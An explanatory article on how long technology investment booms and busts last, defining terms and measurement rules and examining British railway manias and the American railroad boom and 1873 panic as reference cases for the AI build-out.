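# How long technology investment booms and busts last: the historical record and the AI build-out

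## Technology booms and how their length is measured

A technology boom is a period in which money flows into a new technology unusually fast. Investors bid up the shares of companies that own or supply the technology, and those companies spend heavily on building things such as railway track, power stations, internet cable, or data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Such booms have recurred since the British railway boom of the 1830s. Many ended in steep falls in share prices that ruined investors, though the technology often proved useful anyway. AI has been in a boom since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

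Anyone who plans around that money will want to know, from earlier cases, how much longer investment in a technology is likely to continue once it has run for some years. The answer can differ by years, or even decades, depending on what one counts and from when, so the definitions have to come first.

### Boom, bust and bubble

A boom is a period of unusually fast growth in the share prices of a technology's companies, in spending on building the technology, or in both. A bust is the fall that follows, from peak to trough. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. Anyone with the figures can check whether these happened. For example, the best-known index of British railway shares stood at 167.9 in the summer of 1845 and at 60.5 at the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). That is a drawdown of 64 percent.

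A "bubble" is a boom and bust in which prices rose higher than reasonable expectations of future profits could justify, so using the word requires a judgment about what was reasonable to believe at the time. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch, distinguishes bubbles from other booms in the same way. Its opening example is eToys, an online toy shop that investors valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000, about a third more than the store chain Toys "R" Us. eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, an amount Toys "R" Us took in a day. eToys closed in March 2001.

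Goldfarb and Kirsch concede that even eToys was a boom and bust, not a bubble, if someone in February 2000 had good reason to expect profits large enough to justify the price. A determined analyst can find a story to justify almost any price. To get around this problem, they call an episode a bubble when many novice investors bought in and a recognizable story about the technology was circulating. This definition is workable, but who was buying and what they had heard are only indirect evidence of whether the price was wrong.

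Other economists define "bubble" differently. Eugene Fama, quoted in *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018), requires an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and doubts that share prices ever meet this definition. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Robert Shiller describes a kind of contagion, in which news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm that spreads from person to person. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) count any large boom followed by a crash, without judging what the shares were worth. They also point out that nobody calls a rise a bubble until after the crash.

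Whether an episode counts as a bubble can depend on the definition. British railway shares soared in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, which is a bubble in the everyday sense. But investors kept paying for construction, prices recovered, and returns ended up better than the market's, so Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, concludes that it was not a bubble in the economists' sense. The bigger Railway Mania of the 1840s is still in dispute. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, considers it a convincing demonstration that markets can misjudge, while other economists have tested railway share prices statistically and found that dividends, growth and risk account for them. After more than 170 years, specialists still disagree about whether the Mania was a bubble but agree on when the shares peaked, so "boom and bust" is the better unit for measuring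 length.

One way to forecast from past cases is to use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable cases, such as the share of booms that ended in a bust within five years. The cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class, and the base rate depends on which cases it includes.

### Three series, three calendars

A technology that needs physical infrastructure can be followed through its companies' share prices, their capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as railway track or chips), and the public's use of the technology. These measures can peak years apart.

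The 1840s railways are the clearest case of a boom whose end date depends on the measure used. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows that share prices peaked in mid-1845 and fell for about four years, while investment in the lines kept rising until 1847. Even in early 1850, at the bottom of the share market, investment was far above its 1845 level. Use of the railways also grew during the bust. Multiplying the miles in service by the revenue per mile in Odlyzko's figures gives industry revenue of about £8.8 million in 1845 and £13.8 million in 1850, with one small dip in 1849. The boom therefore ended in 1845 if measured by share prices and in 1847 if measured by investment, but had not ended by 1850 if measured by revenue.

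Railway spending lagged share prices partly because of how investors paid. A subscriber to a new line in the 1830s might put down £2 on a £50 share and owe the rest in instalments, which the company called in as construction proceeded. When share prices turned, which can happen within a week, the owners of a half-built railway were still committed to years of further spending. A similar lag seems likely wherever building is slow, though its length will depend on who has promised money to whom.

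EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) makes the same distinction between a bubble in asset prices and the overbuilding of infrastructure in the real economy, and says the two typically occur together. The railways fit this pattern if it allows for a two-year gap between them.

Each series therefore needs its own dates.

| Series | Start | Peak | Trough | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | The low from which prices first double within two years | Highest point before the fall | Lowest point before recovery | First return to the old peak, after inflation where figures allow |
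| Capital spending | First year of growth clearly faster than before | Year of highest spending | Lowest year after the peak | First year back at the old peak, if one comes |
| Use | About 1 percent adoption or, without such data, first sale to the public | Highest level before a fall; without a fall, the point where growth flattens | Lowest level after a fall, if there is one | First return to the old peak |

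The doubling rule for shares follows Greenwood and colleagues, who look for industries whose shares returned at least 100 percent over two years, both outright and relative to the whole market. The second condition excludes industries that merely rose with the market. A run-up is a large price rise over a stated period, and it is a useful measure because one can identify it without knowing what prices do afterward.

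Peaks and troughs also need a rule, so that a brief fall in prices doesn't count as a bust. The *Supplementary Material to "How to Identify and Forecast Bull and Bear Markets?"* describes a five-step procedure by the economists Pagan and Sossounov. It first marks every point that is higher or lower than all the prices within a set window on either side. It then makes highs and lows alternate by keeping only the most extreme where two or more of the same kind occur in a row. The third step discards turning points close to either end of the data. The fourth removes full cycles that are too short, and the fifth removes most single rises or falls that are too short.

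Some technologies have no share prices that can be used to date a boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that many important technologies reached the market through private companies, or through firms so diversified that their share prices hardly tracked the technology.

Spending figures are usually annual, so the timing of a peak is uncertain by some months. A decline in spending can also be hard to interpret, because construction slows when a network is finished as well as when it fails. Odlyzko found that British railway investment declined in the early 1840s mainly because the lines planned in the previous decade were nearing completion. A network may never again need as much spending as in its peak year, so spending can stay below its peak without indicating failure.

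Use is better measured by total revenue than by revenue per unit of infrastructure. Revenue per mile of British railway fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850, while total revenue rose by more than half. Shareholders suffered because the companies had spread the traffic over far more track, much of it on poorer routes, not because the public had stopped traveling.

A trough is only the point where a fall stops. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, applies this definition strictly in its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. It put the trough of the 2007–2009 recession in June 2009, although payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. NBER's way of counting months is also worth using. It counts a fall from the month after the peak through the month of the trough, so a peak in March and a trough in September make a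 fall of six months.

### Where the count starts

The measured length of a boom depends heavily on the start date chosen. Suppose engineers build the first working version of a new kind of battery in 1990, and a company puts one on sale in 1998. Shares in the battery makers begin their first big rise in 2003 and peak in 2007. The boom can correctly be measured as 17 years from the invention, nine from the first product, or four from the start of the price rise.

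Suppose an analyst uses the battery boom to forecast the boom in a second technology, which went on sale five years ago and whose shares took off two years ago. The second boom has four years left if both are counted from the first product, or two if both are counted from the price rise. But if the analyst measures the battery boom from its price rise (four years) and the second boom from its first product (five years), the second boom should have ended a year ago. This mistake is easy to make because histories of different technologies start at different points.

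Electricity is a real example of this difficulty. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, the Pearl Street power station in New York from 1882 and the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls from 1894. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) start the era when the technology reaches 1 percent adoption in the median industry and end it when the adoption curve flattens. For electric power in American manufacturing, that gives 1894 to about 1929, or 35 years. Starting from Pearl Street would make it 47 years, and from the light bulb 50. They are not sure that 1 percent is the "right" figure, but they also apply it to computers, so their two eras are at least comparable.

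These periods measure how long adoption took, and a boom in electrical shares could be far shorter. November 2022 is when a popular AI product was released. AI research began decades earlier, and the rise in AI share prices and the surge in construction need separate start dates.

### Booms that people forget

The most famous book on financial manias is Charles Mackay's *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, first published in 1841. Mackay lived through four great British investment manias, but the book contains almost nothing about them. The 1852 edition appeared soon after the railway collapse but mentions it only in a footnote. Odlyzko found a possible reason in the files of the *Glasgow Argus*, where Mackay, as editor in 1845, had been one of the Railway Mania's keenest supporters.

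Even a huge crash can be missing from the best-known book on the subject, so a boom that ended quietly is likely to be left out too. Most standard works omit or misdescribe the railway mania of the 1830s, which left its investors reasonably content. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* deliberately excludes business cycles without a financial crisis. The boom in American health-sector shares is also rarely discussed, though they more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65 percent a year on average for three more years. Greenwood and colleagues date the shares' first significant drawdown to 1981.

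Goetzmann (2015) warns in *Bubble Investing* that dwelling on a few striking crashes "ignores the base rate for bubbles". One of his early examples is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose shares doubled in 1602. The chart looks like a bubble to a modern eye, but the price did not fall back to its old level until 1683. An investor who sold in 1603 would have waited 80 years to be proved right.

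A boom becomes famous when the fall is fast and deep, so a sample drawn from memory probably contains too many busts and, though this gets less attention, too many short booms. The usual comparisons for AI (railways, electricity, the internet) are all famous cases.

The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not speculation followed, including polyester and the laser, which had no boom and bust. They compare choosing cases by outcome to studying the diets of champion racehorses without asking what the losers ate. The run-up rule of Greenwood and colleagues applies a similar approach to share prices. Neither method increases the number of historical events. Goetzmann and colleagues caution that a single event such as October 1929 appears in every overlapping three-year window that includes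 it, so a count of dozens of episodes may rest on one or two events.

### Booms that have not ended

The full length of a boom is unknown until it ends, which makes average lengths hard to calculate. Suppose three booms began at the same time. Two ended after three and five years, and the third is still running after eight. Leaving out the third gives an average of four years. Counting it as if it ended today gives 5.3 years, but the true average must be higher because the boom is still going. The third boom's length should therefore be recorded as "at least eight years".

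The same problem arises wherever the data stop. One set of industry share prices that Goetzmann and colleagues use ends in 1938, which cuts off whatever was in progress. They repeated the work with only booms and crashes from before 1936, so that each had a full three years of aftermath, and the results did not differ significantly.

It also takes time to tell that a boom is over. Pagan and Sossounov discard turning points near the end of the data because an apparent peak may turn out to be a pause. The NBER's committee has taken between four and 21 months to announce a turning point in the American economy. The longest delay was for the trough of March 1991, which it announced in December 1992. If AI shares had peaked last month, the fall so far would look much like any other dip.

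Only booms that lasted at least as long as the present one can help estimate how much time it has left. For a boom in its fifth year, this rules out every boom that ended in its third, which shrinks an already small sample. It is unclear whether a boom becomes more likely to end as it ages. Lunde and Timmermann (2000), in *Duration Dependence in Stock Prices*, found that the longer a rising stock market had lasted, the less likely it was to end. Zakamulin (2022), in *Revisiting the duration dependence in the US stock market cycles*, used more than two centuries of American prices and found the opposite for all but the longest 7 percent of rising markets. Both studied the stock market as a whole, and a boom in a single technology may behave differently. The fact that a boom has lasted several years is therefore weak evidence either that it is nearly over or that it will continue.

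## British railways, 1830s to 1860s

Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, in the mid-1830s, the mid-1840s and the mid-1860s. Investors funded the same technology in the same country each time, so most of the difference in how long the manias lasted must have other causes. Much seems to have depended on who had promised to pay for construction and how firm those promises were.

Most of the dates and amounts below come from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. The starting dates mark the first rush of new railway schemes, because the dates when share prices first doubled are harder to establish. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the country produced in a year.

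| | 1830s | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1835 | Late 1843 | 1862 |
| Share price peak | 1836 | July 1845 | Shortly before May 1866 |
| Share price trough | Between 1837 and 1843 | October 1849 | 1867 |
| Spending peak | 1839 | 1847 | Between 1862 and 1866 |
| Spending trough | 1843 | 1856 | Uncertain |
| Spending at its height | 2.0% of GDP | 7.3% of GDP | About 2.5% of GDP a year, 1860–65 |
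| Total spending, as a share of one year's GDP | About 14% | About 28% | 15–20% |

### The 1830s: a crash, then good returns

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830. It carried less freight than its promoters had hoped but far more passengers, and it made a profit from the beginning. The line was only about 30 miles long, but other promoters used its results as a guide to lines three or four times as long, and investors backed these longer lines before any had opened. Britain had 338 miles of railway in service at the end of 1835, and Parliament approved another 956 miles in 1836.

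The crash came in the spring of 1837, when a bubble in the United States burst and caused businesses to fail on both sides of the Atlantic. Odlyzko estimates that British investors had committed more than 8 percent of GDP to railways at the height of the boom. Most lines cost about twice what their engineers had estimated, and by the end of 1843 investors had spent about £70 million. Annual spending rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11.0 million in 1839, through a depression and a crisis in which the Bank of England nearly had to close. Investors kept paying largely because of the kind of share they had bought.

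### How calls worked

Railway companies sold partly paid shares, which worked like this:

1. Promoters announced a line. A subscriber who put down £2 on a £50 share took on a legal duty to pay the other £48 when the company asked for it.
2. The deposits paid for surveys and for taking a bill through Parliament. The company needed an act of Parliament because only Parliament could force landowners to sell.
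3. If the bill passed, construction began about a year later. Every few months the company sent out a "call" for another £3 or £5 a share, until the shareholders had paid the full £50.
4. A shareholder who wanted to leave could sell, but the buyer took over the remaining calls. If a shareholder simply stopped paying, the company could sue or take the shares back.

The owner of a partly paid share still owed the rest of its price, often much more than the share was worth. Suppose a shareholder has paid £10 on a £50 share, and the line's prospects worsen until a fully paid share would be worth only £35. The shareholder still owes £40, so the share is worth minus £5. In the late 1830s, some sellers paid people to take such shares.

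Shareholders could vote to abandon a project, but in the 1830s they almost never did, because they had already spent a lot of money on the lines and would earn nothing from a half-built railway.

By June 1835, for example, shareholders in the London and South Western Railway had paid £10 on each share, and the market valued the share at £5.50. For most of the next two and a half years, the price stayed below what they had paid in. A shareholder who paid every call for more money and bought a proportional part of each new issue had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843, instead of the expected £50. The resulting shares were worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 came to 9.7 percent a year on the money invested, when government bonds yielded about 3 percent.

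Dividends across 52 established railways rose from 4.3 percent of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847, according to research by Campbell that Odlyzko cites. Investors at the time wanted at least 4 percent from shares a little riskier than those of the Bank of England, so the 1843 dividends barely justified the risk.

Whether the 1830s mania succeeded depends on when returns are measured. In January 1840, shareholders in a group of the principal lines, excluding the three best-placed large companies, had paid in £18.0 million for shares worth £14.9 million. By 1843 the returns were adequate. They looked excellent in 1845, but by then interest rates had fallen and the next mania was pushing up share prices. The above-market returns took seven or eight years to arrive. Odlyzko concludes that the lines were financial successes but not the "triumphant successes" that one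 enthusiast called them.

Six prominent railways cost 204 percent of their 1836 estimates and by 1843 brought in 80 percent of the predicted revenue, according to a table that Odlyzko takes from the historian M. C. Reed. They earned 4.5 percent on capital instead of the 10.3 percent promoters had promised, but the original forecast was so high that investors still found the lower return acceptable.

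### The 1840s: building on after the peak

By late 1843 harvests were good, interest rates were low and railway dividends were rising. Most other investments from the manias of the 1820s and 1830s had failed, which made railways look safe by comparison. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

Share prices peaked in July 1845, and the number of approvals peaked a year later. The parliamentary timetable explains much of the delay. Companies that wanted a hearing in 1846 had to submit their plans by November 30, 1845, and plans for about 800 schemes met the deadline. Parliament spent the first half of 1846 considering them, and most of the construction and calls on shareholders for capital came after that.

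| Year | Railway spending (£ million) | Share of GDP | Railway revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 9.8 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 |

The share index fell 64 percent over 51 months. Spending more than tripled during the first two years of that fall, and a severe banking panic in the autumn of 1847 had little effect on it. Many shareholders blamed the low prices on the calls and expected a recovery as soon as construction stopped, so they did not see the falling market as a sign that the lines were poor investments.

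Calls on shareholders could delay a fall in spending but not prevent it. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of railway between 1844 and 1846, but only eight miles in 1850. By the end of 1850, companies had opened only about 4,000 of the 8,000 miles and had abandoned or postponed most of the rest.

### How big was it?

Railway spending reached 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847, half of all investment that year. The figure of 13 percent sometimes quoted for the 1840s boom fits total investment across the economy, which averaged 12.9 percent of GDP over 1846–48 in Odlyzko's yearly table and peaked at 14.6 percent in 1847.

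The totals for the whole boom are harder to reconcile. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) gives £200 million, or 40 percent of a year's GDP. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) gives 15 to 20 percent for both the 1840s and the 1860s. The yearly figures for 1845 to 1850 add up to £158 million, or 28 percent of an average year's GDP in that period. This is probably the best total to use because it has definite start and end dates. It is still about twice the 1830s total, and the money was spent faster.

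### Odlyzko's demand test

Odlyzko thinks that an investor in 1845 or 1846 could have worked out with a little arithmetic that the new lines would disappoint. The industry's revenue was £4.5 million in the year to June 1843 and £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. It would have had to reach £30 million to £50 million by 1850 to satisfy the industry's investors.

Hardly anyone wrote such a figure down at the time. It is implied by what people planned to build and the dividends they hoped for. Odlyzko gives the steps in his longer study, where the range is £30 million to £60 million:

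1. **Capital.** Investors had put about £71 million into working lines by late 1845. Lines under construction had permission to raise £51 million in shares, and Parliament authorized another £95 million in 1846. That makes £217 million. Many people expected a network of at least 20,000 miles, which at the promised £20,000 a mile would cost £400 million.
2. **Profit.** Investors had their eyes on dividends of 10 percent. On £200 million to £400 million of capital, that requires £20 million to £40 million a year.
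3. **Revenue.** If running costs take a third of revenue, which was optimistic, revenue has to be one and a half times profit, or £30 million to £60 million.

The revenue needed to pay the dividend is *dK* / (1 − *c*), where *K* is the capital, *d* the dividend rate and *c* the share of revenue spent on running costs. Even with the lower capital figure of £217 million and a dividend of only 5 percent, the railways needed about £16 million a year. They did not earn that much until 1853.

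A large increase is possible for a new technology, and railway revenue had grown about tenfold in the dozen years before 1845. So the test also needs an estimate of how much traffic the railways could win. Railway companies employed "traffic takers", who counted the stagecoach passengers on a route and assumed that twice as many would go by train. This method had predicted the revenue of the 1830s lines remarkably well, partly because its errors happened to cancel out.

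Odlyzko applies this calculation to the whole country to estimate what a national railway network could earn. Tax records show how many seats stagecoaches offered in 1834. If three-fifths of those seats were filled, passengers travelled about 358 million miles that year. Twice that distance at two pence a mile would bring in just under £6 million a year, and a proportionate amount of freight would add about £3 million. A national network could therefore expect about £9 million a year, but the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines added up to at least £24 million, apparently because competing lines had counted the same passengers several times.

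Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, which weakens the claim that £9 million was the most anyone could reasonably expect. The method behind that claim assumed that the economy would stand still, and freight in particular grew much faster than it allowed. Even so, investors needed at least twice as much revenue as the railways earned.

The argument is also limited because it adds up expectations for the whole industry, while the share index covers a small number of established companies. The industry's plans could have been impossible as a whole even if a particular company's share price was sensible. This may partly explain why Odlyzko and the economists who defend the share prices of the 1840s have not settled their dispute.

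The enthusiasts predicted the industry's eventual size more accurately than its timing. Railway revenue was still only £26.4 million in 1860 but had reached £109.4 million by 1905. Britain and Ireland had nearly 24,000 miles of railway in 1920.

### The 1860s: building on credit

After the 1840s many towns still wanted a railway, but few people wanted ordinary railway shares, which paid an average dividend of 1.83 percent in 1850 and 3.06 percent in 1858. Bonds and preference shares, whose owners were paid before ordinary shareholders, returned 4.63 percent in 1858 and almost never defaulted. They were safe because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow and expected ordinary shareholders to absorb losses.

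Promoters in the 1860s found ways around those limits. As Odlyzko describes it, a small group, often centered on a construction contractor, would obtain an act of Parliament for a new line. The group put in little or no money of its own but made it look as if ordinary shareholders had paid up. It could then sell bonds and preference shares to people who believed they had the usual protection. New finance companies supplied much of the money. The boom continued even though short-term interest rates several times rose high enough to hurt ordinary businesses.

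The railway boom of the 1860s ended around May 1866, when Overend, Gurney, a London finance house that had moved into railway finance, failed. A string of bankruptcies had already begun to expose how promoters were paying for the new lines. Share prices fell before the failure and steadied by the end of June. They fell almost as far again in early 1867, when investors discovered that some of the large, respected railways were in trouble too.

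One of these was the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway. Between 1856 and 1866 its capital doubled from £8 million to £16 million, while its revenue rose only from £0.8 million to £1.2 million a year. Most of the new capital was in preference shares paying 5 percent, so the extra £8 million cost £0.4 million a year, all of the extra revenue. Running costs also rose. The directors kept up the dividend on ordinary shares by charging repairs to the construction account and hiding a bank loan of about £500,000. Samuel Laing, who took over as chairman in 1867, told shareholders that they would have been better off burning the £4 million spent on extensions.

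The fall in prices was mild by the standards of the 1840s. An index of leading London shares, most of them railways, stayed between roughly 90 and 120 throughout the 1860s, so it cannot have lost much more than a quarter of its value. The fall still shocked investors, because they had come to think of the big railways as safe.

Railway capital grew by about £107 million between 1860 and 1865 and by £74 million in the following five years. These official figures omit some of the disguised borrowing, so the exact year of peak spending is uncertain. But promoters raised most of the money between 1862 and 1866, and there is no sign that construction kept growing for two or three years after the crash, as it had in the earlier manias. This is probably because the 1860s lines depended on lenders who could stop lending, whereas in the 1830s and 1840s thousands of shareholders were legally obliged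 to keep paying. Any prediction from the railways of how long construction will outlast a fall in share prices therefore depends on which kind of funding is involved.

### Traffic after the busts

Use of the railways kept growing through all three busts. After the crash of 1837, the network expanded from 540 miles to 2,044 miles by 1843, and revenue per mile then rose by another 13.5 percent in two years. Total revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, with no dip in 1849, according to Odlyzko's yearly totals. These totals are more reliable than the smaller increase given earlier, which comes from multiplying mileage by revenue per mile. Revenue doubled again by 1860.

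The evidence for the 1860s is less direct. The railways earned 4.37 percent on their total capital in 1865, 4.01 percent in 1867 and 4.83 percent in 1872. Since their capital had also grown, profits before interest and dividends must have risen by more than a quarter between 1865 and 1872. The industry as a whole recovered from the bust in about five years, although many of those who had financed the new lines did not.

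### Was the network worth the losses?

Historians disagree about whether the railways were worth what investors lost. The *Economist* wrote in 1855 that they were an honor to the country mechanically, but that "commercially, they are great failures". Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of the money they put into the 1840s boom, but that society lost much less because the track remained in use. He also thinks there is a serious case that railway construction kept Britain out of the depression that hit continental Europe in 1846–47.

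William Quinn, co-author of a general history of bubbles, argues in Harford (2025), *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the mania left Britain with a badly designed network that has caused problems ever since, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. The branch line to Harrogate is a small example. Its promoters expected it to be the town's only railway and to earn £20,000 a year. Construction cost four times the estimate, two other lines reached the town, and the branch earned £10,557.

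The disagreement is partly about what to compare the network with. Britain was probably better off with these railways than with none, but a planned network might have served the country as well for less money, if Parliament had been willing to plan one. Odlyzko told Harford it is debatable whether society's gains in the 1860s outweighed investors' losses.

The answer may also differ from line to line. A shareholders' committee at the York and North Midland Railway calculated what its lines earned after interest on debt, grouped by when Parliament had authorized them. Lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65 percent. Those from 1845 earned 4.15 percent, and those from 1846, the year after share prices peaked, earned 0.07 percent.

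## American railroads and the panic of 1873

American railroad companies financed the boom after the Civil War mainly by selling bonds, which are tradable loans on which the company promises fixed annual interest and repayment on a set date. Buyers of new bonds owed nothing more after the purchase, unlike British shareholders of the 1840s, who had to pay further installments on their shares for years when the company demanded them. An American company with a half-built line therefore had to keep finding new lenders.

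The boom lasted about eight and a half years, from the end of the Civil War in April 1865 to September 18, 1873, when the bank Jay Cooke and Company closed. In that time the network doubled from about 35,000 miles to about 70,000, based on the yearly additions in NBER's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026), which draws a parallel with AI companies' recent borrowing, puts peak construction spending at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP. Spending on British railways had reached 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847.

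### Borrowing to build

Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction, which Ahamed attributes to the small size of the stock market. Some earlier American lines had relied on shares. In 1844 the Baltimore & Ohio had $7 million in shares and less than $1 million in bonds, according to Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908). By 1871 the industry had $1.5 billion of bonds and $1.2 billion of shares outstanding, according to Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States*. If Ahamed's percentages are right, the bonds came to a little under a fifth of GDP.

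Debt makes a railroad fragile because the interest stays the same when revenue falls. Suppose a line costs $10 million and the company borrows three-quarters of that at 7 percent, so it owes $525,000 in interest a year. If it earns $700,000 after running costs, it can pay the interest and leave its shareholders $175,000, a 7 percent return on their $2.5 million. If those earnings fall by a third, to about $467,000, it can't pay the interest and defaults. Had shareholders put up all the money, the same fall would have cut their return from 7 percent to 4.7 percent, and the company would have survived.

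Many railroads were weak before the panic. Companies had built competing lines along the same routes and lines through thinly populated states with little traffic. Of about 350 railroads, only some 100 still paid a dividend in the fall of 1872, according to Ahamed. The government had given some railroads land to help them, but Cotter (2016), in *Essays on Finance and Real Activity during the U.S. National Banking Period*, found that these grants made a railroad more likely to fail. Perhaps the grants encouraged companies to build where there were few customers.

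### How the credit ran out

The panic began with one railroad and its banker:

1. Jay Cooke had become famous by selling government bonds to the public during the Civil War. He then undertook to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a planned railroad from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. The money from each sale of bonds was to pay for more track.
2. Buyers lost interest. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 unsettled the European markets that had supplied much of the money for American railroads. In 1872 it came out that another company, the Union Pacific, had used a shell company to inflate its costs and collect larger government subsidies. By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track.
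3. Cooke's bank filled the gap with its depositors' money. They could ask for it back at any time, but money spent on track would not return for years. One of the bank's partners had objected in the fall of 1872 that this was cruel to the depositors, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
4. On September 18, 1873, the bank stopped paying out. Ahamed blames the large New York banks, which had refused to lend it any more. The bank's own announcement blamed two weeks of heavy withdrawals by depositors and by its Philadelphia office.
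5. Other borrowers lost credit. Depositors ran on other banks, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and investors dumped railroad bonds in general. Cotter found that the wave of railroad failures made it harder for the rest of the industry to raise money.
6. Railroads that couldn't sell bonds stopped building. Expanding the network had occupied about a tenth of the country's non-farm labor and about half of its metal production, according to Virginia Tech's *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*, so the halt threw people out of work far from any railroad.

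Some of the people who lost money had never bought a railroad bond. Cooke's brother Henry lent out the capital of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which held the savings of many formerly enslaved people, to try to keep the family firm in business. The bank was among the first institutions to fail, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

### Construction fell before the panic

Railroad construction had been falling for months before Cooke's failure, which is usually taken as the end of the boom. The table gives the miles of line added each year and the freight carried by thirteen railroads. A ton-mile is one ton carried one mile.

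| Year | Miles added | Freight (billion ton-miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 1,177 | 2.16 |
| 1867 | 2,249 | 3.03 |
| 1869 | 4,615 | 4.22 |
| 1870 | 6,078 | 4.92 |
| 1871 | 7,379 | 5.57 |
| 1872 | 5,870 | 6.42 |
| 1873 | 4,097 | 7.48 |
| 1874 | 2,117 | 7.73 |
| 1875 | 1,711 | 7.84 |
| 1876 | 2,712 | 8.74 |
| 1877 | 2,274 | 8.75 |
| 1878 | 2,665 | 10.68 |
| 1879 | 4,809 | 13.07 |
| 1880 | 6,706 | 14.48 |
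| 1881 | 9,846 | 16.06 |

Railroad construction was already falling before the panic. In the first half of 1873, companies laid 1,587 miles of main-line track, 46 percent less than in the same months of 1872, according to quarterly figures in NBER's *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*. In the last quarter, after the panic, they laid 64 percent less than a year earlier. Weak bond sales probably started the decline, and the panic made it worse.

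The exact peak is uncertain. The yearly series peaks in 1871, but the quarterly series from the *Railroad Gazette*, which starts in 1872, shows 7,160 miles for 1872, well above the 5,870 in the table. Part of the difference may come from when each source counted a mile as built. In a note to a third series, NBER warns that some companies may have reported a line only after finishing all of it.

Both series reach their low in 1875, when additions in the yearly series were 77 percent below the 1871 peak. Yearly additions stayed below that peak for nine years and passed it in 1881, eight years after the panic. Ahamed says the panic set the network back by half a decade, which is also reasonable, because by 1879 companies were building more than they had in 1873.

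It is less clear why the slump lasted so long. Liberty Street Economics offers two explanations. The first is that railroads and other businesses had made too many bad investments and needed years to work off the debt. The second is that the government kept money scarce. In 1874 President Grant vetoed a bill to issue more of it, and in January 1875 Congress committed the country to return to the gold standard in four years. Building picked up in 1879, which fits both explanations, because the four years had just ended and traffic had had time to catch up with the track. If scarce money was the main problem, the eight-year recovery is weaker evidence of how long a technology takes to recover from overbuilding.

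### How many defaulted

Within two years of the panic, a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, according to Ahamed. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) compiles default rates for American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2010, weighted by value. The worst episode was from 1871 to 1879, when more than half of the bonds by value defaulted. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, puts defaults in 1873–1875 alone at 36 percent of the market. In 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, the rate was 6.7 percent.

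If a default crisis is dated from the first year in which more than 2.5 percent of bonds default, this one began in 1871, two years before Cooke's bank failed.

The share of companies that failed is harder to determine. About 115 railroads had gone bankrupt by September 1874, a third of the 350 companies that Ahamed counts. But the 1880 census counted 1,174 companies that owned finished lines, according to the U.S. Census Office's *Statistics of Railroads*, and 115 is only a tenth of those. The share of bonds by value is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many tiny companies one includes.

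A railroad in default usually kept running under a court-appointed receiver while the company and its lenders worked out who would bear the loss. Stanford GSB (2011) compares this arrangement to modern Chapter 11 bankruptcy. But Cotter (2021), in *Off the Rails*, found that receivers lacked the legal powers to maintain full operations, and that local banks hurt by the defaults lost deposits and made fewer loans.

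Giesecke and colleagues found no significant effect on national output in the 13 default crises they studied, apparently because large companies that could no longer sell bonds borrowed from banks instead. But in 1873 the banks were also in trouble, so Cotter's results are probably a better guide to this case.

### More freight, less money

Use of the railroads kept growing throughout the slump. The thirteen railroads in NBER's *Freight Ton-Miles, Thirteen Railroads for United States* carried more freight every year from 1873 to 1879, for a total increase of 75 percent. In 1882, these railroads carried about two-fifths of the national total in NBER's *Revenue Tons of Freight Carried One Mile, All Railroads for United States*.

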